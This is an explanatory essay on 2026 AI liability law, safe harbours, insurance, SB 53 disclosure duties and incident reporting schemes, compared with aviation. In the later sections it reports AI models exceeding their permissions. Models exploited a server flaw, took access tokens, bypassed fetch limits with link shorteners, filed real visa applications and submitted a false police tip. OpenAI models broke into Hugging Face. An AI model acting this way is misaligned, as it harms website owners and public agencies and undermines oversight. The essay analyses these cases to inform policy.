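Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that it regulated models by their size and cost, which might give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data.

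The first objection has merit, because developers can reach a given ability with much less computing as methods improve. But that is a reason to cover more models rather than none. The second is weaker because the duty of care concerned only critical harm, so a developer whose model summarised emails would have had little to prove about that use. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a disclosure law that uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers dropped liability provisions after the industry lobbied them.

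### Safe harbours and AI liability in 2026

The United States has no general AI liability law, so an injured person relies mostly on each state's ordinary rules on negligence and defective products. Since January 2026, California has barred companies from escaping liability by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

Several states have moved in the other direction by adopting safe harbours, which protect companies that follow a stated practice. Morgan Lewis (2025) describes the Texas law, Venable (2025) describes Utah's disclosure rule, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *State AI Legislation Report* (2025) describes Utah's law on mental health chatbots. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* covers SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026.

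| State | What the company does | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Substantially follows a federal risk-management framework or state guidelines, or finds the violation through its own good-faith testing | A defence against penalties under the state's AI law |
| Utah | Tells people throughout a conversation that they are dealing with AI | Protection under the state's AI disclosure law |
| Utah | Keeps and follows a written safety policy for its mental health chatbot | A defence for the developer in some cases |
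| California | Has a state-approved auditor check its system | A court may count the audit in its favour |

The Texas protection for faults that a company finds itself is the most useful of these, because companies that test thoroughly have less to fear. But it protects them only from enforcement of the Texas AI law by the state's attorney general, not from lawsuits by injured people.

California's protection is much weaker than its sponsors first intended. An earlier version, summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. The weaker protection seems sensible while the auditing industry barely exists. The state has until May 2027 to publish its criteria for approving auditors, and a presumption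 would have given legal force to standards that nobody had yet written.

A bill in Illinois would have gone much further. SB 3444 would shield developers from liability when their models contributed to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage (Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). Developers would qualify if they had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). OpenAI supported it, saying that the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people use the technology. Weil told Fortune (2026) that the approach was "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection in return for very little.

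Weil is right about the exchange. In the first example, the company saved only $10 million by taking a $50 million precaution, and under the shield it would save nothing unless skipping the precaution counted as reckless. Vaccine makers gave up more for their protection. The FDA had to approve their products, and a tax on those products compensated the injured, whereas the Illinois bill's main condition was publishing reports. In 2008 the Supreme Court limited lawsuits over medical devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review, and Galasso and Luo found that litigation over those devices then fell. AI developers could earn similar protection by passing an equally demanding test, but no such test exists.

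In July 2026 Illinois enacted a different law, which requires the largest developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. For a company with billions in revenue, a fine of that size matters less than what an audit might reveal to customers or courts. Virginia has ordered only a study of independent verification, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426*.

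Members of Congress disagree about whether to reduce or expand AI developers' liability. The RISE Act of 2025 would give developers immunity for some errors if they met conditions such as publishing detailed technical documents (congress.wiki). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to make developers of AI agents liable for hacking if they fail to install reasonable safeguards. Their bill would apply when a developer knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack, so a developer could not protect itself simply by not testing (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). Congress has passed none of these bills.

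### Who pays for safety in the AI supply chain

Most companies that use AI do not build their own models. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market in which one provider supplies several competing companies, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency loses money or reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce such accidents by paying for more safety training. Each agency's cost per unit of business is

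a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the amount of safety data the agency collects for itself and n is the amount the provider collects for everyone. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the provider's general data carry over to the agency's work. The cost of accidents is b, β measures how quickly more data prevent them, and a is the cost that remains with perfect training.

Each agency has a target level of safety and collects enough data to close any gap left by the provider's training. If β is 1, doubling the cost of accidents raises the target by about 41 per cent. Competing agencies set higher targets than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a safer chatbot lets each of them take business from the others. But competition also leaves them with less money to invest, so more competition can sometimes lower total safety.

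The provider's training helps every agency, but the provider receives only part of the gain through its fees. If it receives half, ρ is also 0.5 and agencies pay a fixed subscription, Tsoy's formulas imply that it collects a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. As long as the agencies keep adding their own safety training, they reach the same level of safety, but they duplicate work that the provider could have done once. When they rely entirely on the provider, any underinvestment on its part makes the chatbots less safe.

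In this model, a minimum standard never lowers safety, and it raises safety if it is stricter than the level the market would produce. It also costs money, and if it is too strict, agencies may decide against using AI or the provider may leave the market. Heavier fines work in much the same way, because they raise b. Subsidies increase both safety and profits, but taxpayers fund them.

Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophes and covers only smaller errors that more training data can steadily reduce. It assumes that regulators enforce the rules perfectly. It also assumes that safety training never makes an AI model less useful, so it cannot represent a trade-off like the one in Claude Fable 5's biology filters. The results are reasonable for travel agencies, whose customers can complain or go elsewhere. They are a weak guide to an attack on a hospital, whose patients never chose the AI model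 and cannot respond by switching to another.

### Whether insurers would make developers safer

Insurance could make a judgment-proof company face the full harm. Suppose the law required the company in the first example to buy $10 billion of cover. If the accident risks are yearly, a fair premium would be $200 million a year without the $50 million precaution and $100 million with it. The company would take the precaution because it would save $100 million in premiums. But if the insurer could not tell whether the company had taken the precaution, it would charge the same either way. The company would then have even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, because the insurer would pay for all the harm. Economists call this moral hazard.

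Trout (2025) asks in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* when insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh moral hazard. Insurers can inspect a company, charge it according to its risk, make it bear the first part of any loss, or refuse to cover it. They can also pay for safety research that no single company would fund. Trout thinks this does the most good for rare, very large accidents that harm people other than the customer, because customers already punish companies for faulty products and managers tend to underestimate disasters that have never happened. Frontier AI fits this description, and competition for market share also pushes developers to spend less on safety.

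Trout does not expect the market to produce this result on its own, because ordinary policies usually exclude catastrophes. A broad insurance mandate would do little good if insurers could meet it with limited cover for routine claims. He proposes a narrow mandate that covers only catastrophic risks and encourages a few major developers to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. Developers could not meet the requirement simply by insuring themselves through a subsidiary.

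Trout works for a company that insures AI, although it did not fund the research. He lists many ways insurers have failed in other industries. Some underpriced their policies to win customers, some settled for box-ticking, and some encouraged clients to hide information to avoid liability. A single mutual insurer would reduce underpricing by removing the competition for customers, but it might make concealment worse if its members preferred not to know about one another's faults.

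The hardest part is setting the premium, since no insurer has a record of AI catastrophes. Insurers faced a similar problem with nuclear power, and American law now requires each operator to buy $500 million of private cover and all of them to share further costs, up to about $16 billion in total. Because an accident at one plant costs every operator money, they all have a reason to watch each other. AI developers in a mutual would have the same reason, but they would have to share detailed safety information and get regulators to confirm that antitrust law allows it. The premium would also push some products off the market. In the example, a product would have to earn at least $150 million a year to cover the premium and the precaution, and some products that earned less would be worth far more than that to the public.

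## Safety disclosure: California's SB 53 and the investigations of 2026

Insurers, courts and regulators can act only on dangers they know about, and the company that builds an AI model usually knows more about the model's faults than anyone else. A disclosure law makes the company publish or report some of what it knows but leaves it free to release the model. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's disclosure law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls it the first US law on the safety of the most advanced AI.

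### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million a year have the most to do. They must:

- publish a safety framework that says which abilities they would treat as dangerous, how they would reduce the risk and who in the company is responsible, and review it every year;
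- publish a report on each new model before they release it, including the results of their risk assessments;
- send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of their models, normally every three months;
- give employees an anonymous way to report dangers inside the company.

All frontier developers must also report any "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days from discovering it, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger, according to Brookings. The law, as published on Counsel Stack, requires the report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model.

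Few incidents qualify under the law. It counts deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or by a model that its developer can no longer control. It also counts harm from a catastrophe, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one event. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

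Employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks can take a concern to the attorney general, to federal officials or to a manager with power to investigate. A company that punishes them for it can face a lawsuit. This protection covers only these employees, so an engineer on another team who notices the same danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes, so the law's effect depends mostly on what other people do with the disclosed information.

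### The first year

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by failing to follow its own published framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The group said the framework required extra safeguards at that level against misbehaviour by the model itself, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also work alone for long periods. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

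Before SB 53, a developer that broke its own safety promises risked only embarrassment. Now it may be breaking the law, since SB 53 bans false statements about whether a developer follows its safety framework. But developers write these promises themselves and can leave them vague. The law sets no minimum standard, so a cautious lawyer would advise a developer to promise less.

OpenAI now has two such documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that meet the law's computing thresholds, while its older Preparedness Framework also describes practices that go beyond what the law requires. This is a sensible way to organise the rules, but it may limit how many of OpenAI's promises a regulator can enforce.

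Outsiders know much less about the incident reports. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the California Legislature exempted them from the state's public records law, though the attorney general or the emergency office may share them with lawmakers, the governor and the federal government. The state must publish anonymized summaries starting in 2027. Until then, the public cannot tell how many reports developers have filed, if any.

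The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that threatened some states' broadband funding and told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration needs a court or Congress to do it.

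The Justice Department has since announced a task force on "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI, which takes over the work of an AI task force announced in January. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists its six aims, which include coordinating the department's civil lawsuits about AI but do not mention SB 53 or state laws. SB 53 also allows for a more orderly handover to federal rules, because the state can let developers meet the law's incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard.

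### Why disclosure costs less access than a licence

A licensing rule makes every product wait for approval, including the safe ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model is worth $2 million a day more to its users than the one it replaces. A 60-day licence review then costs them $120 million. Publishing a safety report instead costs the developer perhaps $3 million in staff time and delays nothing, because the developer writes the report while testing the model. The licence is the better policy only if it prevents at least $117 million more harm than the report does.

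SB 53 lets a developer describe a danger accurately and release the model anyway, whereas a licensing authority can keep a dangerous model off the market. Disclosure prevents harm only if somebody reads the report and can respond. The patients of a hospital under attack cannot respond as a diner can to a restaurant's poor hygiene grade, because they never chose the AI model that helped the attacker.

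Companies also cannot disclose what they have not found out. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so a developer that rarely looks for incidents will have few to report.

### What Anthropic reported in October

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes actions its models took on real websites during tests and internal work. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* summarizes the cases. Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server and used it to run its own commands and finish the calculation. Mythos 5 took access tokens from the settings of a local government's property map and used them to reach public data that normally costs money. Several models used link-shortening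 services to get around limits on their web-fetching tool.

An unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found and submitted the real form, which *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) identifies as a State Department visa application. The model filed 20 incomplete applications, one in May and the rest in August. The department processed none of them.

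In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a police page about an unsolved murder, the model submitted a tip. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description", although the page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal. Its instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information, but not from submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content, not trying to deceive anyone.

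The police site marked the tip as spam, so no detective saw it. Anthropic's own assessment was that these cases had "minimal real-world impact", and statements from the police and the State Department support it. In Philadelphia, though, the police's spam filter, not an Anthropic safeguard, limited the effect of the mistake.

The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". By the dates in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and nine more to tell the police. SB 53 doesn't cover false tips, but nine days would have met its reporting deadline. Most of the delay came before discovery, when a reporting deadline has no effect.

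### The order of events

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, was already investigating Anthropic by then.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the false tip |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that models it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts searching its own test records and stops its cybersecurity tests |
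| 30 July | Anthropic reports three break-ins by its models |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers the false tip |
| 30 September | The FTC confirms that it is investigating AI companies |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the Philadelphia police |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report; the White House tells all AI companies to disclose incidents |
| 14 October | The FTC demands documents from Anthropic and OpenAI |
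| 26 October | The FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives |

Sources disagree about why the FTC began its investigation. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that it was under way before OpenAI's disclosure in July. *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (Infobae, 2026), citing Reuters, attributes it to incidents reported since July. The investigation was public nine days before Anthropic's October report, so that report cannot have caused it.

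The report may not have caused the later demands either. Walker cites the New York Post's account that on 30 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was already preparing to demand documents and testimony. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* adds that the agency wanted documents on privacy policies and safeguards as well as incidents. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, first reported the demand for testimony on the day Anthropic's application to list its shares became public. In that application, Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law.

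Anthropic's disclosure had one direct effect. The visa applications prompted the first action of the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, according to Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. On the day of Anthropic's report, the task force said that AI companies must notify affected parties and fix the problem. Its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement, as Aydogan (2026) noted in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

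### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has also published accounts of its own failures. After the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, then restored one kind of work at a time. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold.

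The autumn pause was slightly shorter but broader. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it had stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection, and its strongest models keep testing the barriers. A central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

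The account is useful because other developers can copy the fixes. But OpenAI chose what to include and published it at least a month after work resumed. SB 53 probably didn't require any of this disclosure, since nobody was hurt. OpenAI said the pauses brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and customers and investors learned that its containment had failed. A developer that paused quietly, or not at all, would have avoided the embarrassment.

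### When silence is cheaper than a report

A company that has found a fault does better by reporting it only if

p_r × F_r < p_s × F_s

where p_r is the chance of punishment if it reports, F_r is the penalty in that case, and p_s and F_s are the chance and the penalty if it stays silent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a silent company has a 10 per cent chance of exposure and a $50 million penalty, so silence costs $5 million on average. If it reports, the penalty falls to $20 million but the chance rises to 60 per cent, and the average cost is $12 million. Reporting makes punishment six times as likely but only two and a half times smaller, so the company keeps quiet.

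The government can give companies a reason to report the faults they find by cutting the penalty for a reported fault to below about $8 million, or by raising the penalty for a hidden one above $120 million. Only the cut gets companies to look for faults. Suppose a search costs $1 million and has an even chance of finding a fault, and repairing the fault saves $3 million in other losses. If the company has to report what it finds, a discovery also raises its expected penalty from $5 million to $12 million. The search then loses $3 million on average. A heavier penalty for hiding faults doesn't change this, because a company that doesn't search has no known faults to hide. If the penalty for a reported fault falls to $5 million, the same search gains $0.5 million on average.

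A company that searches further for safety incidents can find more that it then has to explain. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 test records and found three break-ins. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the company had missed a batch and that a wider search found a fourth break-in, from January.

Developers had some reason in 2026 to expect punishment for being open. On 29 September a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, though Hugging Face might have revealed the break-in anyway, so OpenAI's disclosure may not have added much to its legal risk. Infobae reports that the FTC's investigation includes METR, an independent research group that both companies had used to analyse their incidents. This is more worrying, because if outside investigators have to deal with the FTC themselves as a result of being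 hired, companies will be slower to hire them and fewer groups will want the work.

However, Anthropic kept publishing after the FTC's investigation became public. It may have thought that the incidents would come out anyway, or that openness would win trust. What one company did in a single autumn does not show what the others will do.

The usual remedy is to protect companies that report, but critics object that immunity shelters negligence. In the example, a company could justify spending up to $5 million to prevent the fault, because that is the penalty it expects if it stays silent. If reporting removed the penalty, preventing the fault would save the company nothing in penalties. It could run careless tests, report every break-in and pay no penalty, while the website owners bore the losses. So protection has to depend on the company's conduct as well as on whether it reported.

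### How aviation gets pilots to report

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a reporting scheme. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the reports to NASA, which has no power over pilots, creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

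A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA an account of what went wrong. NASA's analysts may call with questions. They then remove the part of the form that identifies the sender, stamp it with the date and return it to the sender as proof of filing. They remove other identifying details and add the account to a public database. If they see an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or others who can fix it.

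The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, but it can still act if it learns of a violation some other way. In that case it records the violation but waives the fine or suspension if the person:

- reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it;
- broke the rule inadvertently;
- has not been found to have committed another violation in the past five years.

The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or cases that show a pilot is unfit to fly. Reports of accidents and crimes also lose their confidentiality, and NASA passes them to the authorities. A careless pilot can therefore use the protection only once, for an honest mistake.

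The system received about 400 reports a month in its early years and now receives about 8,000. The total has passed two million, and NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. Reporting rose more abruptly in Denmark, where a 2001 law gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment. Reports went from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Flying in Denmark cannot have become 60 times more dangerous in a year, so controllers must have begun reporting mistakes they had previously kept to themselves.

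It is harder to show that the reports prevent crashes. The risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008, and a joint team from industry and government credits its own analysis of safety data, but aircraft and training also improved. NASA itself warns that the reports cannot measure how common a problem is, because people choose whether to file. Reports also help only if somebody acts on them. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, investigators found that government data already contained more than 15,000 cases of planes and helicopters coming close together there.

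### Reporting schemes for AI

The FAA's scheme for individuals does not fit AI developers well. About 8,000 people report each month, so any one of them is hard to identify. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, and a description of an incident would often reveal which company was involved. Pilots also share the danger they report, since they are on the plane. The FAA's separate scheme for airlines is a closer match because it doesn't depend on anonymity. An airline usually avoids a fine for an inadvertent violation if it finds the violation itself, tells the FAA before the agency learns of it and fixes the cause.

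AI incident reporting has little of this protection so far. New York's law is due to take effect in January 2027, and the European deadlines come from a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the EU AI Act.

| Scheme | What developers report | Deadline | Who receives it | Protection from penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | State emergency office | None |
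| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours | A state office | None |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | EU's AI Office | None |
| White House demand, October | Security incidents involving their models | Immediately | Super Intelligence Force and those affected | None at first |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System, for comparison | Anything unsafe, by choice | 10 days to qualify for protection | NASA | Yes, for inadvertent violations |

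Aviation collects reports of near misses as well as accidents, and a warning from the United crew's near miss in 1974 would have helped TWA. SB 53 mostly requires reports only after someone is hurt. On 16 October three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. They define a "control near-miss" as an event that could foreseeably have become a serious incident, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Including near misses is an improvement, but the agencies' definition of an incident covers only "uninstructed" actions. Ferguson told Reuters that the records showed AI systems following their instructions and not acting on their own, Infobae reports. If companies adopt his reading, they could leave out many of the cases that alarmed people. The Philadelphia tip is hard to classify, since nobody had told Claude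 not to submit forms.

In October the task force warned developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A month later it changed its approach. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, citing Bloomberg, reports that officials urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, because the threat of punishment might stop companies from sharing important information. That concern is justified, but a general limit would protect reckless developers as well as unlucky ones. It would be easy to add the aviation conditions, under which a company loses its protection if it acted deliberately, keeps repeating the same failure or causes serious harm.

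The administration has also chosen the wrong people to receive the reports. NASA works as a go-between because it cannot punish pilots. According to Hoefer, the task force gave the job of designing the AI reporting process to Emil Michael, who wrote the memo that justified the Pentagon's penalties on Anthropic. Ferguson, whose agency is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, also sits on the task force, so either company would be reporting its faults to its own investigator. An independent office without enforcement powers could collect the reports and share the lessons. A separate rule could require companies to notify those affected, such as the Philadelphia police, within a few days. That notice could not be anonymous, because the people affected need to know who was responsible.
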